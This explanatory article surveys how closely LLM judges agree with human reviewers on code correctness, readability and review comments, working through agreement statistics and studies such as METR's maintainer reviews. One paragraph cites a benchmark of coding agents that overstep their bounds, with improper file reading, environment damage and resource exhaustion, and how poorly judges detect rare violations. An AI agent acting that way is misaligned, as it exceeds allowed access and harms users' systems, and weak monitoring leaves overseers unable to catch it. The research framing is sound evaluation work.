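# Agreement between LLM judges and human reviewers on code quality

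## What is an LLM judge of code, and how is its agreement with people measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades work. In software, that work is usually a piece of code, a proposed change to a program, or a reviewer's comment on such a change. The judge gives a verdict, a score or a preference, which experienced developers would otherwise provide. Models are used mainly because developers are slow and expensive. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering, cites a survey in which 84% of researchers in the field agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialised knowledge it takes. Whether a model's grade can replace a developer's depends on how often the two match. Agreement can be measured in several ways, which can give very different results for the same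 judge.

### How developers review code

Developers keep most software in a repository, a shared store of the code and the history of every change to it. Work often starts with an issue, a written report of a bug or a request for a feature. A developer, or nowadays a coding agent, writes a patch, a proposed change meant to resolve the issue. Reviewers see the patch as a diff, the list of lines it would add and remove. The developer submits it with a description as a pull request, automatic tests run on it, and other developers read it and comment on particular lines. A maintainer, someone with authority over the repository, then merges the patch, asks for changes or refuses it. Researchers who build benchmarks from such histories use the term "golden patch" for the human-written change that was merged.

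A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If an issue reports that a date parser crashes on 29 February, a test can feed the parser that date and confirm that it no longer crashes. The test would still pass if the patch duplicated forty lines from an existing helper function, used meaningless variable names, or ignored how the rest of the repository handles errors. It doesn't assess readability, design or fit with the repository, and a maintainer may reject a patch over any of them.

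Tests are an incomplete measure even of correctness. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, point out that benchmarks define correctness entirely by test suites whose coverage nobody has validated, so a solution can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. For some code, such as web scraping or AI model training, He and colleagues note that good tests are hard to write.

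### What a judge receives and returns

The judge receives a prompt containing the item to grade, the criteria, and usually the task or issue that the item should address. The criteria may be a single word ("correct") or a rubric, which is a written list of points to check. Some prompts also include a reference solution, such as the golden patch. The judge can then compare the item with a known good answer, but it may mark down a sound patch that solves the problem another way. If the prompt has no reference solution, the judge has to work out from the issue and the code what a good answer would be.

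The simplest output from an LLM judge is yes or no. Baltes and colleagues reproduce such a prompt from a study of software requirements. It names and defines one quality, and the model must answer "yes" or "no", give an explanation, and provide an improved version. A prompt for judging code can take the same form, with a patch in place of the requirement and a quality such as readability. Another common output is a score, such as 1 to 10 for clarity. In pairwise judging, the model compares two candidates for the same task and picks the better one. A few set-ups extend this to ranking a longer list.

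The rating format affects how agreement figures can be interpreted. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports that practitioners prefer pass/fail labels when the next step is also pass/fail, because people and models use neighbouring values on a five-point scale inconsistently. Pass/fail labels give less detail, so a developer cannot tell from a single "fail" whether the fault lies in the logic or the naming. Jarmak's usual remedy is to ask several narrow yes/no questions instead of asking for one broad score.

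Some automatic scores use a language model but don't count as LLM judges. CodeBERTScore, for instance, turns a candidate solution and a reference solution into lists of numbers and measures how close they are. He and colleagues exclude such methods from their definition because a similarity score cannot assess code without a reference or give reasons.

Benchmark builders use LLM judges to grade answers that tests can't check. Makers of review tools and datasets use them to sort review comments. For example, *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model rates comments so that the better ones can be kept. Judges also pick among candidate solutions. In one experiment that He and colleagues describe, a model fine-tuned on human judgements re-ranked ten code samples per problem, and taking its first choice raised the share of problems solved from 21.2% to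 31.1%. Model developers also use judges' verdicts as training rewards, so the model being trained can learn the judge's mistakes.

### The thing judged and the reference

Studies of "code quality" cover three different questions. Correctness is whether the code does what the task requires. Readability and design concern whether the next developer can understand the code, change it safely, and recognise it as belonging to the repository. The usefulness of a review comment is whether it raises a real problem that the patch's writer would want to know about. A judge may do well on one of these and badly on another, so a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

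The figures also depend on the reference, which is the set of verdicts researchers compare with the judge's. Execution labels, one kind of reference, come from running tests. They are easy to produce, repeatable and independent of any reviewer's opinion, but they miss whatever the tests don't check, so when the judge and a label differ, the judge is sometimes right. A judge that matches execution labels has shown that it can predict test results, but test results are only part of what a maintainer considers.

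Expert labels come from developers who read and grade the items. Baltes and colleagues describe a careful procedure in which two or three experts grade a first batch together and write down decision rules. They then grade further batches separately, measure their agreement, discuss the differences and amend the rules until agreement is high and stable. Many studies do less. The level of agreement among experienced reviewers also limits how closely a judge can be expected to match them.

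The remaining kind of reference is what developers did, such as merging a patch or changing the line that a comment pointed to. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) takes part of its reference from an editor extension that shows a programmer two completions and records which one goes into the file. Such records reflect real work, with consequences for the person choosing, but they are hard to interpret. A maintainer may close a good pull request because someone else fixed the bug first, and a developer may ignore a correct comment.

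### Accept or reject

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Its trouble is that two raters who accept nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, whatever the code is like. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ is chance agreement, the agreement expected if each rater kept the same acceptance rate but gave verdicts at random. If the human accepts a share $h$ of the items and the judge accepts a share $j$, then $p_e = hj + (1-h)(1-j)$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

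Take an invented case of 100 patches. The human accepts 80 and the judge accepts 90; both accept 74 and both reject 4.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human accepts | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Human rejects | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Raw agreement is (74 + 4)/100, or 78%. Chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74. So

$$\kappa = \frac{0.78 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} = \frac{0.04}{0.26} \approx 0.15$$

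On the verbal scale of Landis and Koch, which many papers borrow, anything from 0 to 0.20 is "slight" agreement.

Kappa indicates a problem with this judge, and separate error rates for good and bad patches show what it is. The false acceptance rate is the share of patches the human rejects that the judge accepts, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false rejection rate is the share of patches the human accepts that the judge rejects, here 6 of 80, or 7.5%. The Youden index, which comes from medical testing, is the judge's acceptance rate on good patches minus its acceptance rate on bad ones, here 74/80 − 16/20 = 0.925 − 0.80 = 0.125. An index of 0 would mean that the judge accepts good and bad patches at the same rate.

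So a judge with 78% agreement accepts four of every five bad patches. A script that accepted every patch without reading it would agree with the human on 80 of the 100, two more than the judge, but its kappa and Youden index would both be zero. When most of the code is good, a judge can have high agreement and still rarely reject bad code.

The names of these errors vary between papers. Jarmak counts a defect as the positive result, so a "false positive" is a good patch that was wrongly flagged. When acceptance is the positive result, a "false positive" is a bad patch that was accepted. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion.

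Many judges give a score, and someone then picks a cut-off for acceptance. A stricter cut-off usually lowers false acceptance and raises false rejection, so both rates and the Youden index describe the judge only at the chosen cut-off.

### Why the same judge can score 56% or 89%

Raw agreement depends heavily on the share of items that are good. It would change with the mix of patches even if the judge always accepted 92.5% of good ones and 80% of bad ones.

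| Share of good patches | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 50% | 0.13 | 0.125 |
| 80% | 78% | 74% | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 95% | 89% | 88% | 0.10 | 0.125 |

Kappa changes far less than raw agreement when the mix of good and bad patches changes, but Jarmak still warns against comparing kappas from sets with different mixes. Error rates within each class stay the same, at least as long as the bad patches are equally hard to spot in each set. In practice, the difficulty often differs, and the same judge can have quite different false acceptance rates on a benchmark full of crashes and one full of subtle logic errors.

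When one class is very rare, kappa can be near or below zero even if two raters agree on almost every case. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, compares LLM judges with human annotators on several kinds of violation. For one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, kappa was 0.85 on improper file reading but −0.01 on damage to the system's environment and −0.02 on exhausting its resources. The paper attributes the negative scores largely to rarity. Agents seldom committed these violations, so chance agreement was close to 1 and a few disagreements on the rare cases were enough to push kappa below zero. This is a fair defence of the judge's raw agreement, but it doesn't show that the judge can catch the violations, which is presumably its purpose. If both raters pass every case, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

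One way to avoid this problem is to report agreement on each verdict separately. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a statistical guide for medical researchers, divides the number of items that both raters put in a class by the average number they each put there. For the 100 patches, this gives 74/85, or 87%, on acceptance but only 4/15, or 27%, on rejection, which shows that the raters seldom agreed on which patches to reject.

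The same guide shows that kappa depends heavily on how chance agreement is defined. Cohen's version calculates it from each rater's own acceptance rate. Scott's version uses the average of the two rates for both raters, which lowers kappa slightly, to 0.14, for the 100 patches. A third version sets chance agreement at 50%, as if both raters tossed a fair coin, and gives 0.56 for the same table. All three have been called kappa in the literature, so readers can badly misinterpret a "kappa" reported without its formula.

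The number of bad items in a sample matters more than the total number of items. The false acceptance rate above rests on 20 patches, so changing one verdict moves it by five percentage points. In Jarmak's example, 20 items in every 1,000 are clear defects, so a random sample of 100 will contain about two, and missing one of them moves the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. The remedy is to include extra bad items deliberately, then weight the results to match the real proportions of good and bad items before reporting any overall figure.

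### Scores on a scale, and more than two raters

On a scale from 1 to 10, ordinary kappa treats a 7 against an 8 as just as wrong as a 1 against an 8. Weighted kappa charges for distance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items to which the human gave $i$ and the judge gave $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. With quadratic weights the penalty is $(i-j)^2$, so a seven-point gap is penalized 49 times as heavily as a one-point gap.

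In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, for example, two of the authors graded 100 review comments by hand, settled their differences by discussion, and compared the result with the model's grades. Unweighted kappa was 0.85 for relevance, 0.76 for conciseness and 0.64 for clarity. The paper reports substantially higher values with quadratic weights, as one would expect if most disagreements were small. Small disagreements can still matter, depending on how the grades are used. If a tool discards every comment below 7, only disagreements across that cutoff matter, and quadratic weighting barely penalizes one between 6 and 7.

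Rank correlation compares only the order in which the human and the judge place the items. Spearman's version ranks the items by the human's scores and again by the judge's, then computes an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. This suits a judge whose job is to sort candidates. Neither rank correlation nor correlation on the raw scores detects leniency, since a judge that scores everything two points above the human has a perfect correlation but will still pass code that the human would fail. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 LLM judges on material other than code. It found that 36 passed a correlation threshold of 0.80, but only 27 of those reached the top tier in a second test, which measured kappa against the agreement among human annotators.

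With several human reviewers there is no single verdict to compare, so Fleiss' kappa compares their verdicts in pairs. For each item, it takes the share of pairs that agree. If three of four reviewers accept a patch, three of the six pairs agree, which gives 0.5. The average of these shares over all items is $p_o$. $p_e$ is the sum of the squared shares of all verdicts that fall in each category, as Moons and Vandervieren (2025) explain in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*. Both values go into the same formula as before. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's version, not Cohen's, to many raters.

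A single unusual rater can lower the figure. In a textbook example that the guide reworks, five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal, and one of them calls traces abnormal nearly twice as often as the others. Fleiss' kappa is 0.44 for all five and 0.74 without that one. The estimate of 0.44 is imprecise because it rests on only 20 traces, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 0.67.

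Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected by chance,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

and it copes with any number of raters, with gaps where a rater skipped an item, and with categories, ranks or numerical scores. For two raters and yes/no verdicts it is Scott's version with a small correction for sample size, so the 100 patches again give about 0.14. Krippendorff's own thresholds, which Baltes and colleagues recommend to software researchers, are stricter than the Landis and Koch labels: discard data with alpha below 0.667, draw only tentative conclusions up to 0.8, and treat data as reliable from 0.8 upwards. Jarmak accepts no universal cut-off for kappa, on the ground that the tolerable level depends on the decision and on what a mistake costs. For a judge that gates patches the second position seems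 the more sensible one, since none of these coefficients separates a lenient judge from a harsh one.

### Choosing between two candidates

In pairwise judging, the natural measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same candidate as the human. Guessing gives 50%. Many models have a position bias, favoring the first or the second candidate regardless of content. The usual check is to run every pair twice with the order swapped. Position-consistent accuracy counts only the pairs in which the judge chose the same candidate both times.

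Counting only the pairs on which a judge makes the same choice in both orders can make it look more accurate than it is. Mittal and colleagues report both this position-consistent accuracy and overall accuracy for 13 judges. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.1% on the first measure and 55.6% on the second for code completions. Atla Selene 1 Mini, a small model trained specifically as a judge, scored 63.8% and 19.0% on coding chats. Because 19% is far below chance for a two-way choice, the overall measure presumably counts flipped or unusable answers as wrong. If so, the small judge gave a stable choice on roughly three pairs in ten. Chance levels also differ between the measures, since a judge that guessed at random in each order would score 50% on the consistent pairs but only 25% overall. Position-consistent accuracy should therefore be reported with the share of pairs discarded.

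## How far do human reviewers agree with one another?

If a judge agrees with a developer on 75% of patches, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a second developer would have agreed. Projects seldom measure this, because one maintainer usually decides on a pull request and no colleague decides again without seeing the first decision. The study that comes closest to repeating real merge decisions is from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities.

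### A second look at merged patches

METR studied whether patches that pass a benchmark's tests would also satisfy a repository's maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source repositories, where an automated grader runs tests on each patch. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI agents and 47 golden patches from the same repositories. METR put each patch into a private copy of the repository in its historical state and didn't tell the maintainers where the patch came from. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable.

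The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the 47 golden patches, although all of them had passed the tests and been merged into their repositories. A judge that accepted all 47 would match the projects' original decisions but disagree with about a third of the new reviews. Most of the rejected patches were probably close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated the average golden patch about 90% of the way to mergeable, and around 85% of the patches at 80% or more. METR interprets this to mean that reviewers' subjectivity matters most over the last details.

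The 68% doesn't measure agreement between two maintainers as kappa would. METR split scikit-learn's patches at random between its two maintainers, so no patch had two reviewers. The repositories had also merged all the golden patches, so the figure doesn't measure how often two maintainers would both reject a bad patch.

METR used the 68% to correct the scores of the AI agents. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its corrected score is 34/68, or 50%. The automated grader's scores need no correction because every golden patch passes it. The maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's with the correction and 34.9 points below without it. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

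The adjustment assumes that whatever made maintainers reject a third of the golden patches affects AI-written patches in the same proportion. It is also based on 47 patches, and METR's confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty from that sample size. A standard 95% interval for 68% of 47 runs from about 54% to 80%. Using those two values as the baseline would give a gap of roughly 15 or 29 points, so a gap would remain, but its size is too uncertain to report to a decimal place. The gap also varied by repository, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one maintainer in the study, so the data can't show whether the project is strict or just that reviewer.

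### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers sorted their rejections into three categories. "Core functionality" meant the patch didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, "breaks other code" meant it damaged something elsewhere in the repository, and "code quality" covered verbose code, bad style and departures from the project's standards. All the patches in the main analysis had passed the tests, so rejections of the first two kinds are failures of the tests as much as of the agents. The mix of categories varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing patches. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

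The reviews differed somewhat from real ones. The maintainers had no continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on a pull request, although they knew the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The issues were old, so a maintainer might have recognised a golden patch. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can normally revise their work after comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents can't produce mergeable patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

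The study's relevant figure here is the 68%, which came from asking experienced people to make the decision afresh. The 24-point gap is between maintainers and tests. The study included no LLM judge, so the gap can't be used to estimate how far a judge would be from a maintainer.

Recorded merge decisions give researchers a noisier reference. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests that coding agents had submitted to popular repositories. Only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% had closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or going inactive, and 33.1% showed no visible reason. Clear failures made up 24% of the rejections for Devin and 48% for OpenAI Codex.

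### Defects and matters of taste

When several people grade the same item, they tend to agree more about whether it is right than about whether it is clear. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), three experts rated written answers to questions about code repositories. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84 for correctness and also above 0.8 for completeness, relevance and reasoning, but it was 0.32 for clarity. The gap was smaller in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), where alpha for Java code summaries was 0.81 for content adequacy and 0.58 for conciseness. These figures are for text about code, and agreement on code itself is often lower.

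Human reviewers' agreement on readability can be very low. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), Java developers who rated AI-written snippets reached an alpha of 0.14. Agreement was only a little higher among advanced developers (0.16) than among beginners (0.04). The low alpha is partly a statistical effect of a lopsided sample, since majority ratings classed 93 snippets as readable and only 16 as unreadable.

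Developers who work on the same code seem to agree much more. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) recruited Java developers who all contributed regularly to one codebase and found agreement of 0.78 on readability. That figure is an intraclass correlation, which can describe either a single rater or the average of a panel. The average is always more reliable, so 0.78 isn't directly comparable to an alpha of 0.14. Still, the difference is large, and the paper's explanation, that the developers share a background, is plausible. A team's own developers may therefore set a higher standard for an LLM judge than a panel of strangers would.

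Reviewers can also disagree about correctness. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.31 among three Google raters who judged whether patches were valid, each using their own rubric. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports similarly low agreement among graders who shared a rubric. The graders, 28 paid students at King's College London in seven groups of four, marked introductory Java assignments from F to A++. Average alpha was 0.22 for correctness, 0.10 for elegance and 0.05 for readability.

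The difference between correctness and readability in these figures depends on the agreement coefficient, so it may not be further evidence that people disagree more about taste than about defects. Most of the assignments got high grades, so Messer and colleagues also computed Gwet's AC2, which is designed for data in which one category dominates. It was nearly equal for correctness (0.63) and readability (0.64), and both values are below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667.

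Messer and colleagues also included the same assignment in both batches that each student graded. Of the 22 graders who didn't notice, only one gave it the same grades on all four criteria both times, and the two correctness grades differed by an average of 1.79 steps on the letter scale. The graders were students, 21 of whom had never graded before, so we shouldn't assume the result holds for maintainers. It does show that two reviewers may disagree partly because each is inconsistent, and no judge can be expected to reproduce that inconsistency.

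### Why 75% can mean two different things

A judge that agrees with a human reviewer as often as another human does is not necessarily as good as a human reviewer. Suppose two maintainers, Ana and Ben, each accept or reject the same 100 patches and agree on 75. A judge also agrees with Ana on 75. If the judge and Ben disagree with Ana on the same 25 patches, their verdicts are identical, and replacing Ben with the judge would change nothing. If the judge instead disagrees with Ana on 25 patches where Ben agreed with her, it contradicts both maintainers on those patches and agrees with Ben on only 50 of the 100. Comparing the judge with Ana alone would show 75% agreement in both cases.

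With accept/reject verdicts from two people on the same items, the number of such contradictions follows from the three rates of disagreement. Where the maintainers differ, the judge must disagree with exactly one of them. Where they agree, it disagrees with neither or with both. So the share of items on which it opposes both is

$$u = \frac{d_{JA} + d_{JB} - d_{AB}}{2}$$

where $d_{JA}$ is the share on which the judge and Ana disagree, and likewise for the other pairs. For the judge that copies Ben, $u$ is (0.25 + 0 − 0.25)/2 = 0. For the other judge it is (0.25 + 0.50 − 0.25)/2 = 0.25.

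If all three pairs disagree on 25% of patches, $u$ is 12.5%, and the same formula shows that Ana and Ben each stand alone on 12.5%. By this measure the judge behaves like a third colleague. It could still be worse than one if its lone verdicts all let through security bugs while Ana's and Ben's lone verdicts concern variable names. Checking this requires reading the patches on which one of the three stood alone.

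### Comparing the judge with people on the same items

The remedy is to have at least two people grade the same items as the judge, then compare the judge's agreement with each person to the people's agreement with one another. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) does this for SWE-Judge, which combines several ways of prompting GPT-4o mini. The figures are Cohen's kappas, averaged over all pairs.

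| Items graded | Between people | Between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Patches (APR-Assess) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Generated code (Card2Code) | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Generated code (CoNaLa) | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Code summaries (Summary-Assess) | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The paper concludes that SWE-Judge can reliably replace human evaluators on patches and generated code, but not on summaries. The kappas reasonably support this conclusion for patches. On CoNaLa, the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another, but that agreement is so low that a better reference is needed to tell whether the judge's scores are good. The choice of reference makes a large difference for summaries, where the judge's kappa with individual people is 0.05 but its scores correlate at about 0.4 with the graders' pooled score.

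An average over pairs can also make LLM judges look better than they are if one of the human reviewers is unusual. In *DeepRepoQA*, the rank correlation between LLM judges and experts averaged 0.83, against 0.76 among the three experts. But one expert correlated at only 0.67 and 0.68 with the other two, who correlated at 0.92 with each other. That expert is in two of the three human pairs but only a third of the pairings with judges, so the low correlations reduce the human average more. The judges averaged 0.85 with each of the other two experts, which is good but below 0.92.

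Comparing an LLM judge with a majority vote can make it look closer to human reviewers than it is, because a majority vote smooths out individual lapses and is easier to match than a single person. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three developers labelled 60 AI-written review comments as identifying a known bug, making some other valid suggestion, or being noise. Pairs of developers gave the same label on 48% to 75% of the comments, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the majority on 71.7%. The paper's counts of full and partial agreement allow a fairer comparison. They imply that the judge matched an individual developer on 57% of comments on average, while the developers matched one another on 66%. They also imply that all three developers agreed on 29 comments, and that the judge gave a different label on 12 of those.

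Pereira and colleagues then ran the Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025. The test leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the judge or the absent expert is closer to the remaining experts. The judge's winning rate is the share of experts it beats. Because experts are slow and expensive, the test subtracts a user-chosen margin, $\epsilon$, from the expert's score before comparing. With a margin of 0.2 or less, the judge beat none of the three experts. At 0.3 it beat two, and at 0.5 it beat all three. Pereira and colleagues consider 0.3 reasonable for such laborious work and call the judge a statistically justified substitute for an individual expert. A team that wanted labels as accurate as an expert's, regardless of cost, would set the margin at zero and therefore keep the expert.

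## Do judges and developers agree on whether a short piece of code is correct?

Most early research on LLM judges used short items: a single function, a program translated from one language to another, or a few sentences summarising code. On translation, the best judges came fairly close to the level of agreement between two people. On summaries, some judges barely agreed with people. Much of the evidence on correctness compares judges' verdicts with the results of running the code, not with developers' verdicts. It also comes mostly from models that newer ones have replaced, including GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

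### Judges' scores and people's scores

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, compared automatic scores with human ones on code translation, code generation and code summarisation. They gave 50 tasks of each kind to language models, with three models drawn at random from a pool of 12 for each task, which produced 450 answers. Two people who knew the programming languages compared every answer with a reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5. They first scored two narrower qualities, such as a translation's readability and its consistency with the original, and then gave an overall score. The study used the average of the two overall scores as the human score, which therefore covers more than correctness.

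The simplest method prompts a model once for a score. G-Eval collects 20 scores and averages them. BatchEval scores answers in groups of ten over five rounds, so the model grades each answer alongside others. Wang and colleagues also tried models fine-tuned as judges, and older measures such as BLEU, which measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of the reference answer. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human reference, except in the last row.

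| | Translation | Generation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked once | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, asked once | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| BatchEval with GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Prometheus 2, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.39 | 0.40 | −0.17 |
| Best word-overlap measure | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Between the two people | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

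Wang and colleagues describe the results on translation and generation as near-human. The comparison favours the judges slightly, because an average of two people's scores, like a majority vote, is easier to match than one person's. If the two people's scores have the same spread, a judge's average correlation with each person is

$$\bar{r} = r_{\text{avg}}\sqrt{\frac{1 + r_{AB}}{2}}$$

where $r_{\text{avg}}$ is its correlation with their average and $r_{AB}$ is their correlation with each other. The best judge's figure is then 0.78 for translation, against 0.86 between the people, and 0.65 for generation, against 0.80. "Near-human" seems fair for translation and generous for generation.

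LLM judges are probably well suited to assessing code translation because the prompt includes the original program, which specifies what the new one must do. Wang and colleagues note that models usually copy the original's statements with small changes for the new language, which a judge that knows both languages can check. In one example, a C program used its own random number generator with a fixed seed, but the Python translation called a library function without setting the seed. The human raters gave the translation an average of 3.25. GPT-4o gave it 3 and identified the lost behaviour, but missed a small error in the range of the numbers.

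The generation tasks came from real projects and depended on calling the project's other functions correctly, but the prompt contained only a signature and a short description of each of those functions. Wang and colleagues think the judges didn't understand the dependencies well enough, which would explain why counting shared words with the reference answer worked about as well as the judges did.

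The LLM judges and the human reviewers seem to have used different criteria for summaries. The reviewers wanted a brief description of what the code does, but many models wrote summaries that explained it step by step. GPT-4o gave full marks to a summary with many identifier names and internal procedures, while the reviewers gave it 2.75.

GPT-4-turbo was much better at judging summaries in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues had nine people score 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions. Three people rated each summary, giving separate scores for content, conciseness and fluency. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the judge's score and the median of the three human scores.

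| | Judge and people, Java | Among people, Java | Judge and people, Python | Among people, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Conciseness | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Fluency | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Of the other four judges, GPT-3.5-turbo stayed below 0.2 on content, and the three CodeLlama models were below zero. The smallest CodeLlama gave almost every Java summary a 4.

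GPT-4-turbo's better results probably depend a lot on which questions were asked. Content adequacy measures how much of the relevant information a summary includes, so a judge that rewards detail will tend to agree with people on it. People gave GPT-4-turbo's Java summaries an average of 4.68 for content adequacy and the original developers' summaries 2.97. Agreement was lower on conciseness, which GPT-4o misjudged in Wang and colleagues' example.

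### What a correlation of 0.81 means for single verdicts

A judge can correlate well with people and still give many wrong verdicts. Suppose that the judge's scores and the people's both follow bell curves, and that each side accepts the better half of the items. The share of items on which they give the same verdict is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.81, the judge is right about 80% of items. At 0.69, the best result on code generation, it is right about 74%.

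Correlation doesn't detect leniency, which can make the verdicts much worse. In the same example, the judge wrongly accepts 20% of the items that people reject. If it scored everything one standard deviation too high and the cut-off stayed the same, it would accept about 69% of them.

Correlation also depends on how much the items differ in quality. The answers in Wang and colleagues' sample came from models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, so some were probably useless and others nearly perfect, and such different answers are easy to rank. If the spread in quality were half as wide and the judge made errors of the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.81 to about 0.57. A team choosing among patches that all look reasonable is working with the narrower spread.

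Wang and colleagues also asked the judges to pick the better of two answers or declare a tie. BatchEval, which had the 0.81 correlation on translation, agreed with the people on 65% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 33%. On generation, no method did better than 55%.

### Verdicts compared with tests

Crupi and colleagues asked eight models to judge whether code was correct or wrong, and compared their verdicts with test results. The models judged 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the same eight models. Each judge received a description of the task and a candidate, but no reference solution. The researchers checked the tests first and dropped 26 Java problems and one Python problem because an empty or dummy function could pass.

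The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the tests. The prompt, which worked best for GPT-4-turbo overall, told the model to reason step by step before answering.

| Judge | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.10 | 0.03 |
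| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.21 | 0.10 |

GPT-4-turbo had a very low Youden index in both languages. It accepted 72% of the correct Java methods but also 50% of the wrong ones, an index of 0.22. In Python it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones, an index of 0.11. Because it was lenient in Java and harsh in Python, making it stricter in both would help in Java but hurt in Python.

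Changing the prompt can also make a judge harsher. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models judged short programs from three benchmarks without running any tests. Even with the shortest prompt, they rejected a lot of correct code. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, GPT-4o stopped accepting incorrect code on two of the benchmarks, but it rejected correct code more often.

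Crupi and colleagues read 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections from each of their eight judges to identify the causes. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge missed a bug, such as a missing null check that the description explicitly required. In 32%, it lacked information about other code that the function needed to use, and in 27%, the description was ambiguous. The most common cause of false rejection, at 33%, was hallucination, in which the judge criticised statements that weren't in the function or reported that a requirement was missing when the code met it. Another 19% came from misreading the code. These shares pool all eight judges, including several with a kappa near zero, so the mix for GPT-4-turbo alone may differ.

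Missing context doesn't seem to be the main problem. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 80 Java and 58 Python problems that need only the standard library, the results hardly changed. Judges also miss subtle bugs in patches to a whole repository, which depend on much more surrounding code.

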